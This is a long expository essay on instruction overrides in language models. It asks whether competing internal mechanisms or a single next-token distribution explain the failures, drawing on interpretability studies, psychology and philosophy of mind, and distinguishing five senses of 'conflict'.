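# Competing processes or one next-token distribution: what happens inside a language model when it overrides an instruction

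## Instruction overrides and how a language model picks its next word

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. People steer these models with written instructions, but a model sometimes gives a familiar response instead of the one it was instructed to give. Researchers have studied this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The two main candidates for the next word are Google, which the prompt has just stated, and Apple, the correct answer, which is repeated many times in the model's training text.

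Suppose the model answers Apple. Some researchers say that two processes competed inside the network, and that recalling a fact won out over copying a word from the prompt. Others say that the network computed a single set of probabilities, in which Apple was highest, and that there was no competition. Both sides agree on how the network computes those probabilities, so this section explains that first.

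### From the prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 network design. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small, the 117-million-parameter OpenAI model that Ortu and colleagues used for most of their work. It is tiny by today's standards, but larger transformers go through the same steps with more layers and longer vectors.

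The prompt is first split into a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running total to which every later part of the network adds its output. Because each part can only add to the total, it can remove an earlier part's output only by adding something that cancels it.

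The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block has 12 heads, which are the only components that carry information from one position to another. For example, a head at the final "by" compares the vector there with the vector at every position so far and turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses its own matrix to transform the weighted mixture of those vectors and adds the result to the residual stream at "by". If most of the weight falls on "Google" and the matrix is a copying one, the addition makes "Google" more probable as the next word.

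The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, often treat this as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present. Like earlier work, Ortu and colleagues locate the recall of facts, such as who made the iPhone, in these blocks.

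After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next word. The model multiplies it by one more matrix and gets a raw score, the logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Since every component did nothing but add to the stream, each logit splits into a sum:

logit(Apple) = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feed-forward blocks + contribution of the starting vector

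(The split is exact only if one treats a rescaling step before the final matrix as a fixed factor, which researchers routinely do.) The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With z standing for a logit, and the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary,

P(Apple) = e^z(Apple) / Σ e^z(v)

The results are all positive and add up to one, so a gain for any token is a loss for the others. Dividing one token's probability by another's gives a simpler expression:

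P(Google) / P(Apple) = e^(z(Google) − z(Apple))

If Google's logit is 2 higher than Apple's, Google is about 7.4 times as probable as Apple, whatever the other tokens' logits are. This is why many experiments on overrides report the difference between two logits.

After the network computes the probabilities, a separate, simple procedure picks a token. It either takes the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It then appends the token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

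### Familiar responses, overrides and interference

A familiar response is the output that training has made most likely; psychologists would call it prepotent. Researchers can identify it by removing the unusual part of the prompt and running the model on the rest. For example, given only "iPhone was developed by", a model that has learned the fact continues with "Apple".

Researchers can easily neglect to check that a model knows the true answer before testing whether a false statement overrides it. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only prompts whose true completion the model already gave. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) re-ran the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. In the rest, the false answer did not have to displace a true answer that the model already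 ranked first. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found a similar problem in *Memory vs. Context?*. Several small models hardly ever gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one, but they could not name the author without the false statement either.

An instruction override occurs when the model gives the familiar response although the prompt calls for another, such as answering "Apple" after the "Redefine" sentence. GPT-2 small rarely does this, since it gives the prompt's answer about 96% of the time.

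Interference is the weakening of an instructed response by a familiar one, whether or not the model ends up giving the familiar one. As an example with invented numbers, say Google's logit leads Apple's by 5 when both mentions of "iPhone" in the prompt are replaced by "Zorvex", a made-up product for which the model has no stored maker. If the lead is only 2 with "iPhone" in the prompt, the interference is the 3-point drop. Greedy decoding still prints Google, so there is no override. But if the two words shared all the probability between them, Apple's share would have risen from under 1% to about 12%, and a model that samples would print Apple roughly one time in eight. Whether a given amount of interference ends in an override therefore depends partly on the decoding rule, which is outside the network.

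Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured interference this way. In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the prompt then asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the familiar one is "hospital". For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, "forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" (a log difference of 8.03). When the neutral word "class" replaced "doctor", it was about 19 million times as probable (a log difference of 16.78). "Forest" was more probable in both cases, so a test that looked only at the printed answer would have missed the interference. Average interference was positive in all 11 model settings Wang tried.

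Context-memory conflict is a narrower term for an input in which the prompt gives one answer and the model has stored a different one from training. Fouilhé and colleagues, following an earlier survey, distinguish it from conflicts among several passages in one prompt and from inconsistencies within what the model has stored. A context-memory conflict can occur without any instruction. For example, a prompt might contain the false statement "The capital of Poland is London", followed by an ordinary question about Poland's capital. It is not obvious which answer the model ought to give in such conflicts. A user who supplies last week's football result wants the model to use the prompt, while one whose assistant has picked up a planted falsehood wants it to use what it learned in training.

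Even the iPhone prompt is a doubtful example of an instruction. Dotsinski and colleagues suspected that the model was completing a repeated sentence and that the word "Redefine" had little effect. When they replaced it with other words, including "Fact Check" and "Review", GPT-2 small still gave the false answer at least 93% of the time. When they kept "Redefine" but turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), the true answer rose from 5% to about 50%. This is strong evidence that, in this model, the false answer came mostly from repetition.

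Large models, as well as small ones, sometimes override an unmistakable instruction. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. One was the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers, changed so that a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile". A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, reinterpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence anyway. The researchers scored only attempts whose early steps showed, according to a second model acting as judge, that the altered condition had registered. On these, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B solved 74% of the altered puzzles without the long chain of steps and 38% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70% either way. The familiar response can therefore be a whole method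 of solution as well as a single word. In the simpler Stroop task, where the right answer is the colour of the ink, *CogBattery* (2026) reports that models named the written word 38% of the time, against 4% for people, though the excess was much smaller in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

### Ablation and activation patching

All these results concern the text models output and the probabilities they assign to it. Claims about processes inside the network rest mostly on two techniques.

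In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how the model's output changes. They replace the component's output with zeros or, since zero has no special meaning inside the network, with its average over many inputs. If the model stops copying from the prompt when they ablate one attention head, that head was contributing to the copying.

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved states substituted in. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved state carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

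Patching a state from a run where the model shows a behaviour into a run where it doesn't tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that state. Both tests support conclusions only about the kind of prompts compared.

### Two descriptions of the same event

In the rival-process description, the network contains two causal routes, each of which could produce a different response if the other were disabled. For example, one route recalls that Apple makes the iPhone, and the other copies "Google" from earlier in the prompt. An override happens when recall influences the logits more than copying does. Ortu and colleagues call this a "competition of mechanisms". When they strengthened two of GPT-2 small's roughly 33,000 attention values, the true answer ranked above the copied one in about half of the prompts.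 People who favour this description accept that the network ends with one distribution, but they argue that the distribution alone isn't enough to determine how the network produced it.

On the single-distribution description, a language model is a function from text to next-word probabilities, trained only to get those probabilities right. The word "Redefine" and the false sentence about Google are evidence about how the text continues, and so is everything the model absorbed about Apple. The network weighs all of it in one pass and returns one set of probabilities. Wang mentions a formal version, in which the prompt updates a prior over possible answers. Apple's probability after the redefinition is then the result of that update, and it no more implies a struggle between answers than a 30% chance of rain implies one between rain and sunshine. People who favour this description can accept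 that each logit is a sum of many terms, but they deny that adding terms of opposite sign amounts to a contest.

The choice between the two descriptions affects what counts as an explanation. If there are competing processes, the model said Apple because one route through the network was strong on this input. If there is a single distribution, it said Apple because of its training text and the wording of the prompt. The predictions differ too. If there are two routes, disabling recall should leave copying intact, disabling copying should leave recall intact, and the same routes should appear across many prompts. The single-distribution description makes no prediction about components, but it implies that an answer should shift whenever a change in wording changes what a reader would expect to come next.

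Engineers who think two processes compete inside the model will look for one to strengthen, while others will rewrite the prompt or change the training data. Dotsinski and colleagues found that adjusting attention heads and rewording the prompt worked about equally well in GPT-2 small. Adjusting two heads raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, and rewording the prompt as a question raised it to 50%. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads they could find raised the share only from 15% to 22%. The effects of wording can also vary widely. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on world capitals, and in one of them, Qwen3-14B, the rate of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course".

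Nearly all the mechanistic evidence comes from prompts of this kind, about stored facts, partly because they are convenient to study. A false capital gives the researcher two known words to compare and a single logit difference to follow through the layers, whereas "answer in a formal tone" provides no comparably simple measure. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) similarly criticizes the field as a whole because most of its successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Many of the models studied are also base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

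Few studies examine instructions directly. *The Instruction Gap* (2026), a study of business summarisation tasks, found clear patterns in how models violated instructions but could not isolate a single mechanism behind them. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) located internal vectors, formed just after the model has processed an instruction, that appear to select which circuit handles the task. Those vectors combined non-additively, which makes it risky to assign each component one fixed role, as terms like "copying head" and "recall head" tend to do.

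## The argument that one distribution leaves nothing to be overridden

Read strictly, the single-distribution description implies that a language model never really overrides an instruction. The argument has four premises:

1. At each step, a model's output comes from one probability distribution over next tokens, conditional on the text so far.
2. That distribution is the whole of the model's response to the prompt.
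3. An override requires a controller that upholds the instruction and something else that defeats it.
4. A single function from text to probabilities contains neither.

By this argument, when GPT-2 small is given the statement that Google developed the iPhone and outputs "Apple", it has produced a token that had some probability, and no process inside it has overridden another.

This version of the argument combines claims from several authors, and none of those quoted here defends all of it. Shanahan (2022) comes closest. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he wrote of the bare model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and concluded that such a model doesn't really know or believe anything. He considered the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, but answered that such mechanisms could not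 be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That may be right about belief, but two mechanisms can make different words more likely without either being sensitive to truth.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a large language model as "a language L endowed with a probability measure". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applies this view to instructions in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, stating that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

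### One distribution, many possible insides

It is hard to dispute that one distribution governs each step, but this tells us very little about whether processes compete inside the model. Every distribution over sequences of tokens corresponds to some next-token model, as observed in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026). If two editors quarrel over every sentence of a newsletter before they print it, the newsletters they might print still have some distribution, which determines the probability of each next word. A perfect next-word predictor of the newsletter would capture the results of the quarrels, but the editors would still have quarreled.

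The claim that the distribution is the model's "whole response" is true of a single step if "response" means output. But the argument's conclusion follows only if "response" means everything that happens between prompt and output, and in that sense the claim is false.

Psychologists describe people with response probabilities too. In a go/no-go task, participants respond to one signal and hold back at another. The human participants in *CogBattery* responded on 21.4% of the trials on which they should have held back. If a distribution left nothing to override, those people just had a 21.4% chance of responding, with no response they failed to restrain. Nobody could establish that from the percentage, which would be the same whether everyone failed about a fifth of the time or about a fifth of the people failed every time.

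Neuroscientists have a standard way to separate what a system computes from how it computes it. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguished four "nearly independent" levels at which one can describe a nervous system: the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms that implement the algorithm, and the hardware. A child can add 17 and 25 by counting up or by carrying the one, and get 42 either way. The next-token distribution describes a language model's computation, whereas a claim about competing processes concerns the levels below it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same distinction, arguing that calling a model a system that combines words according to their statistics may describe only its task and leave its algorithm open.

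The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme example of how little behaviour can reveal about the process that produces it. Block imagined programmers making an enormous but finite list of every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It does the same after each later remark, matching the whole conversation so far. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would always reply sensibly.

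Block's machine picks at random, so it also has a response distribution. Suppose that 100 stored conversations open with a question about the iPhone, and that 60 continue with "Google" and 40 with "Apple". The machine then answers "Google" with probability 0.6, and a network with two rival routes might do the same. Philosophers dispute what the example shows about intelligence, but this argument requires only that two systems could match in every output and differ inside.

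One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block's own rough estimate was 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. That reply is less useful for real networks, because their limited size makes their outputs informative about how they work. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so a small system that answers new questions correctly is probably not a table.

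Outputs across many prompts therefore narrow the range of possible algorithms, though rarely to one. Wang, for example, found that interference grew with the model's ordinary preference for the familiar word, except in prompts that redefined a word as its opposite. This is consistent with a recall route that has more influence when an association is stronger. It is equally consistent with a single calculation that needs more evidence to shift a stronger prior expectation.

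### Ways to produce a 60/40 split

Suppose that a model gives "Google" a probability of 0.6 and "Apple" 0.4. It is tempting to read the split as a sign that the model is torn. But at least three arrangements produce these numbers:

- Two processes, each certain of its answer. Copying always gives "Google", recall always gives "Apple", and a hidden switch chooses copying 60% of the time: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.
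- Two undecided processes, each used half the time. One gives "Google" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.
- One process that computes a logit for "Google" about 0.4 higher than the logit for "Apple". The softmax function turns that lead into 0.6.

Infinitely many pairs of processes fit the 0.6. For any probability p above 0.6 and any q below it, using the first process a fraction (0.6 − q)/(p − q) of the time and the second otherwise gives an average of 0.6. Sampling a million answers to the same prompt would estimate the 0.6 more precisely but would not favour any of these pairs.

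Knowing how the network works rules out some explanations. Apart from hardware rounding errors, a transformer computes the same logits every time it reads the same prompt, and only the sampling is random, so no hidden switch flips between runs. Researchers could not have learned this from the network's answers.

A transformer's components add to the logits, so they multiply odds instead of averaging probabilities. If copying favours "Google" over "Apple" by 2.4 logits and recall favours "Apple" by 2, "Google" leads by 0.4 and has a probability of about 0.6. Copying alone would have given "Google" about 0.92, and recall alone about 0.12. But a copying contribution of 0.4 and a recall contribution of zero would produce the same output with no opposition between them.

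### Whether an override needs a controller

*Unable to Forget* (2025) gives some support to the idea that language models lack a controller. The study tested proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts the recall of later material, and found that the models' retrieval accuracy fell to nearly zero as interference grew. The researchers concluded that this revealed "the absence of a true top-down control system", although they said attention acts as a weak filter that the model cannot strengthen on demand.

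Failure under load is not enough to conclude that a model lacks control, because control can have limits. The people who responded when they should have held back had limited control too. Experiments on a model's internal states are needed to find out whether it has an internal setting that selects between the prompt and its stored knowledge.

An override doesn't require a controller. A heating system might have a timer that keeps the boiler off at night and a frost sensor that turns it on when the pipes are close to freezing. On a very cold night, the sensor overrides the timer. The system has two routes to the boiler and a wiring rule that gives one of them priority, but no separate component that decides between them. The whole system also computes a single function from time and temperature to "on" or "off". The argument's fourth premise confuses this function, a mathematical pairing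 of inputs with outputs that has no working parts, with the device that computes it.

Engineers have even built a system of this kind with an explicit control weight. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft from written instructions. Its designers noticed that it often ignored the instruction and did what it would have done anyway. At each step they therefore computed two sets of logits, one with the goal and one without it, and combined them:

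logits = (1 + λ) × (logits with the goal) − λ × (logits without the goal)

In an invented example, the familiar action scores 2 points higher than the instructed one without the goal and 0.5 higher with it. At λ = 0 the familiar action stays ahead. At λ = 1 the instructed action leads by 2 × (−0.5) − 1 × (−2) = 1, so it wins. Raising λ significantly improved the agent's performance. The result is still one distribution over actions, though it combines two separately computed sets of scores, with λ setting their influence. The designers added λ from outside, so the agent is no evidence that training produces anything similar within a language model. It is, however, a counterexample to the general claim that one output distribution excludes a controller.

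A related objection is that next-token prediction is an arbitrary place to stop the reduction. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out that a model could equally be called a "number cruncher", since everything it does is arithmetic. Anyone who rejects that description as too low-level accepts that a true low-level description need not be the only useful one. They also compare a model trained to answer baseball questions with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but not about eggs.

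*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the general mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", which is concluding that a system cannot have some capacity because a simpler description of it is available. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, and it can still produce harmony. Shanahan also distanced himself from the reductive reading in a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He explained that he meant nothing metaphysical by "just" and "really", and that he should have written "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. He wanted to discourage careless talk of beliefs.

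### What survives

The argument doesn't prove that overrides are impossible, but it is right that a split output is not evidence of conflict inside the model. After "She tossed the coin and it landed on", a good model divides its probability between "heads" and "tails" because both are common in such sentences. A lopsided output isn't evidence that there is no conflict either, since large opposing contributions can still leave one answer far ahead.

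The same caution applies to contradictions between answers. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers a model that asserts a conclusion and, under a different prompt, denies that its evidence supports it. In a person this might be akrasia, which here means believing something against one's own judgement of the evidence. But the model's two statements may only reflect the different prompts, so by themselves they give no grounds for calling it akratic.

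A claim that rival processes compete in a language model needs evidence from inside the network, such as ablation results. Without it, "recall defeated the instruction" only restates the fact that the model output "Apple".

### Answers of more than one token

Most answers are many tokens long, but formally this changes little, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats repeated next-token prediction as statistically equivalent to generating the whole document at once. A defender of the argument can therefore refer to one distribution over complete answers, but the objections above apply to that distribution too.

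But if sampling produces "Apple", the rest of the answer depends on that word. The distribution over complete answers is a mixture in which 60% open with "Google" and 40% with "Apple", and the first word shows which branch an answer belongs to. The branching happens in the sampling procedure, so it does not show that the network contains two processes.

Longer answers can also contain a response and its reversal, as when a model writes "Apple" and then corrects itself to "Google" because of the definition in the prompt. A single next-token distribution cannot contain such a sequence. The correction is evidence that later text contradicted earlier text, but it is weaker evidence of separate internal routes, because the same computation could produce it when run on the longer text.

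Shanahan's later note distinguishes the bare model, a function that does nothing until someone runs it inside a larger system, from the chatbot built around it, which behaves. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) extends the point to models that use tools. Their next-token predictions can implement a policy for choosing actions, and the results of each action feed into later predictions. GeneGPT, for example, lets OpenAI's Codex model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while the best score among models without tools was 0.44.

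A system built around a language model may include an ordinary program that checks the model's draft, rejects it if it doesn't follow the instruction and asks for another. That program is clearly a controller, and an engineer can read its code, even though the whole system still has one distribution of outputs for each input.

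## Five things "conflict" can mean

A writer who says that a language model is "in conflict" about an answer may mean at least five different things. From the weakest claim about the model to the strongest, they are a split output, opposed contributions, rival processes, monitored conflict and a conflict of aims. Separate names help because writers can easily mistake evidence for one for evidence of another. Everyday systems such as thermostats are useful for trying out the names because how they work is well understood.

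### Split output

A system has a split output if the same input leads to more than one response with substantial probability. A loaded die that lands on six half the time, and on each other face a tenth of the time, has a split output. The usual measure of the spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible responses. Entropy is 0 when one response is certain and 1 bit when two responses are equally likely. It is about 2.6 bits for a fair die and 2.2 for the loaded one.

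Some research on decisions uses "conflict" in this sense. *The Neural Substrate and Functional Integration of Uncertainty in Decision Making* describes a choice between a risky prize soon and a safer prize later. When the two are about equally attractive, the choice counts as a "decision conflict", and the answers split about evenly. As with failures on the go/no-go task, the even split may only reflect differences between people, none of whom was undecided.

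The output probabilities alone can establish a split output, and a response that appears nearly every time rules one out. Neither finding shows whether anything inside the system pulls in two directions. The loaded die has a lead weight near one face, which makes the opposite face come up more often, and nothing in the die works against that weight. If someone added an equal weight near the opposite face, the two faces would come up equally often again. Counting ones and sixes would not reveal the two weights, but removing one would reveal the other by making the counts uneven.

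Contradictory information is a different kind of conflict because it is a property of the input. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people could take $3 or try to win $10 by guessing which type of card would come out of a 100-card deck. In one example, 94 cards were of one type and six were of two rarer types. Sometimes participants knew that there were three of each rare type, and sometimes only that there were six in all. At other times they received two reports, one giving the split as two and four and the other as four and two. Anyone who trusted the reports equally would estimate the chance of each rare type at 3 in 100 in every case. The 32 people whose data were analysed avoided such bets more when the reports contradicted each other than when the information was vague, and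 a person's aversion to one did not predict their aversion to the other.

Situations that affect a decision differently can therefore have the same expected probability. The term "context-memory conflict" also refers to contradictory information, which may or may not produce any of the five kinds of conflict in the model.

### Opposed contributions

A system has opposed contributions if it combines several terms into one score, and one term moves the score towards a response while another moves it away. If a balance has 300 grams on its left pan and 200 grams on its right, the weights oppose each other, but the output is not split, because the balance tips left every time.

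Researchers have evidence for opposed contributions when they can identify the parts, vary them one at a time and see the score move in opposite directions. Arithmetic alone is not enough, because the same net value can be written as many different subtractions. If a balance has a 300-gram object on one pan and a 200-gram object on the other, the net load of 100 grams equals 300 − 200, but also 500 − 400 and 100 − 0. The first description is correct because lifting either object changes the net load by exactly its weight. If the parts all push the score the same way, or if the terms exist only in the researcher's notation, there are no opposed contributions.

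Some philosophers of physics doubt that even forces really add up. Nancy Cartwright claimed in 1980 that people add forces when they calculate, but that "Nature does not 'add' forces". Massin, who quotes her in *The Composition of Forces*, replies that forces do add in nature, and that component forces and their resultant are both real. For Massin, the resultant consists of the component forces that do not counteract each other. On the balance, that would be 100 of the 300 grams.

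Dethier's *Forces in a True and Physical Sense* traces the disagreement to two ideas of what makes a force real. One ties real forces to pushes and pulls, the other to the accelerations that actually occur. With 300 grams on each pan, nothing accelerates, yet each pan still bears a load. Dethier favours the first idea, partly because physicists use pushes and pulls to construct Newtonian models. By the same standard, a term in a score is real if some part of the system supplies it, even when another term cancels it.

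A chess program that weighs material against king safety is a more complicated case. Suppose it gives a move +1 for winning a pawn and −1.4 for exposing the king. The total is −0.4, so it plays a quiet move that scores 0 instead. The program would take the pawn if a programmer set the king-safety term to zero, but it would still play the quiet move if the material term were set to zero instead. Each term on its own leads to a different move.

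We can't tell from the program's scores and moves whether two processes are competing inside it. They would be the same whether one routine went through the pieces once and added up both numbers or two separate routines each examined the board.

### Rival processes

Rival processes, as in the rival-process description of overrides, are causal routes that each lead from the input towards a different response through their own steps, and each can produce its response without the other. The teams in a tug-of-war are rival processes because each responds to the starting whistle with its own muscles and would drag the rope away if the other let go. The two weights on a balance are not rival processes, because they are inputs to a single beam. The chess program has rival processes only if separate routines compute its two terms, and even then the routes merge when the program adds the scores.

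Ablation can establish that a model contains rival processes if each process still works on many inputs after the other is removed. The claim fails if every intervention that removes one response also removes the other, or if one supposed process produces nothing without the other. Setting a single number to zero gives weaker evidence, as the one-routine chess program shows. The test is harder to apply to real networks because the boundaries between processes are rarely obvious.

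Rival processes do not always involve the weaker kinds of conflict. They can compete without splitting the output, as when the same team wins every tug-of-war. They can also compete without any score adding up their efforts, as when two people run to answer a telephone and the first to reach it speaks.

Processes can also compete without anything detecting the competition. For example, a room might have two thermostats, one that runs a heater below 22 degrees and one that runs an air conditioner above 18. On a 20-degree day, the heater alone would hold the room at 22 degrees and the air conditioner alone would hold it at 18. With both running, if the heater is more powerful, the room stays near 22 degrees but uses more electricity than it would with the heater alone. Each thermostat measures only the room's temperature, so neither detects whether the other machine is on.

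### Monitored conflict

A system has monitored conflict if some part of it detects that its processes are interfering with one another, and this detection changes how they run. The heating and cooling system in the room with two thermostats would have monitored conflict if an electrician installed a relay that switched off the air conditioner whenever it and the heater were both drawing current.

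The idea comes from psychology. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (2001), Botvinick, Braver and colleagues noted that most theories explained what mental control does but not how the brain detects the need for it. This left control as a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that one system measures conflict and passes the result to centres that adjust the strength of control. In their account, much of the conflict comes from crosstalk, which is interference between two streams of processing that share resources. For example, people do much worse at typing from dictation and reading aloud when they do both at once.

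The evidence has to include an internal signal that rises with the interference and an adjustment that depends on the signal. If researchers block the signal and the adjustment still occurs, the system isn't using the signal to regulate conflict. They also have to rule out that the signal is instead responding to something that often accompanies conflict, such as a rare or difficult stimulus.

Even choosing a measure of conflict is difficult. Researchers often multiply the activations of the two competing responses. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, gives an example in which activations of 0.3 and 0.3 have the same product, 0.09, as activations of 0.1 and 0.9. A monitor that used this product would register the same conflict in both cases, although the responses are tied in the first and far apart in the second.

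Saying that a system monitors conflict is also a stronger claim than saying it has a controller, a state or part that determines which of two routes decides the output. A railway worker can set the points before a train arrives, and they then determine its track without anything detecting a conflict. A setting inside a language model that selects between the prompt and stored knowledge would be a controller, but would not by itself show that the model monitors conflict.

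### Conflict of aims

An agent has a conflict of aims if it has two aims of its own that it cannot achieve together in its situation. An example is a nurse who wants both to see her daughter's school play and to keep her promise to work that evening. The relay in the heating system detects and removes a conflict but has no aims, so a system can have monitored conflict without a conflict of aims.

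Behaviour that adapts to obstacles is evidence of an aim. The nurse might try to swap shifts, and if the hospital refused, she might ask another parent to record the play. If the hospital cancelled her shift, she would go to the play. Someone who drives towards the old office on the first morning of a new job is acting from habit and does not aim to get there. A claimed conflict of aims fails if one of the aims is really a habit, or if the two aims belong to different agents.

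A divided committee can have every weaker kind of conflict without having a conflict of aims. Suppose a town committee votes four to three for a new bridge. The votes are opposed contributions to one tally, and the members reached their decisions separately. If the chair responds to the narrow margin by postponing the decision and holding another hearing, the committee also has monitored conflict. If the committee approves this kind of proposal in some months and rejects it in others, it has a split output too. Yet all seven members might want the cheapest safe crossing and disagree only about whether that is a bridge or a ferry.

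A committee's aims could also conflict even when every vote is unanimous, for example if its charter requires it both to preserve the old harbour and to speed up traffic. This assumes that a committee can have aims of its own, which philosophers dispute. Whether the members are divided therefore does not settle whether the committee's aims conflict.

### When a psychological word applies literally

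An engineer can describe split outputs, opposed contributions and rival processes without psychological words. But people who write about overrides also say that a model "recalls" a fact, "ignores" an instruction or "decides" between two answers. Biologists similarly write that neurons prefer certain inputs, that fruit flies decide and that bacteria communicate.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that such statements are literal. In her book *Pieces of mind* (2018), she rejects treating human thought as the standard for everything else. Her claim is about what the words mean. In a post about the book, *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she explains that "neurons prefer" might turn out to be false, but "prefer" refers to the same capacity whether the subject is a neuron or a person. She regards the present restriction of these words to living things as an empirical matter that advances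 in artificial intelligence might change.

Figdor draws one of her arguments from linguistics. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (2014), she compares "pirouette" with "rotate". Being a dancer is part of what "pirouette" means, so a planet pirouettes only figuratively, but planets and dancers both literally rotate. She found that the two most frequent senses of "prefer" in WordNet, a large database of English, are not explicitly restricted to humans. She also used a test for changes of meaning. "The child had a cookie in her backpack and the computer had one on its hard drive" sounds like a pun because "cookie" has two meanings, but saying that infants and neurons both prefer certain inputs does not.

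Another argument is that the same mathematical model sometimes fits both people and much simpler creatures. The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a noisy accumulation of evidence that stops at a threshold. If the options are hard to tell apart, evidence builds up more slowly and mistakes are more common. Psychologists developed the model for people, but it also predicted how fruit flies would choose between two concentrations of an odour. Figdor takes this as evidence that flies and people share a capacity for making decisions.

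Figdor considers the technical view the strongest rival to her own and discusses it in another post, *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*. On this view, a word like "decide" is literal when scientists apply it to a fly, but it refers to something different from human deciding, perhaps a mere pattern of behaviour or a reduced version of the human capacity. Figdor replies that nobody has justified the distinction without assuming from the start that the human version is the real one.

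Her argument from models is more vulnerable. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, points out that the equations of fluid dynamics also predict the flow of road traffic, though traffic is not a liquid. Psychologists already assumed that people make decisions when they built the drift-diffusion model, so its success with people is not our evidence that they do. Other models of decision-making, which include steps such as identifying a goal and retrieving options from memory, do not seem to apply to flies. Figdor accepts that scientists could have good reasons to deny that a body of water makes decisions even if the drift-diffusion model fitted it. Drayson argues that the other models provide the same sort of reasons to deny that flies do.

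In the gambling experiment, Pushkarskaya and colleagues used the softmax function to describe how often each person chose each bet, with the value of each bet to that person in place of a logit. The shared formula is not evidence that a logit is a preference.

There are also options between sameness and metaphor. A review of *Pieces of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Figdor leaves out the possibility that two capacities are similar but not the same, and equally genuine. For example, bats and people can both echolocate, but in different ways.

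In another review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova distinguishes between extending a psychological word from humans to other organisms and extending it to parts of a human. Saying that an attention head "wants" something resembles the second extension, because a head is part of a larger system. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker reject that extension because they think psychological words make sense only for whole animals. Figdor replies that activities are not limited to wholes in this way, since a part of a rotating thing can itself rotate.

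We can judge whether a word suits a mechanism without resolving this dispute, by asking which conclusions a reader would draw from the word and whether the evidence supports them. Trees compete for light without anyone inferring that they want to win, so two rival processes in a language model would literally "compete". "Recall" implies that something stored during training affects the answer when the right cue appears, which researchers can test by ablation. "Ignore" implies that the instruction had an effect inside the model and then failed to influence the answer, so using the word requires evidence of both. "Resist" implies that the model would find other ways to avoid complying if the first one failed, and only evidence of a conflict of aims would justify that.

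## Psychological models of the Stroop task as a precedent

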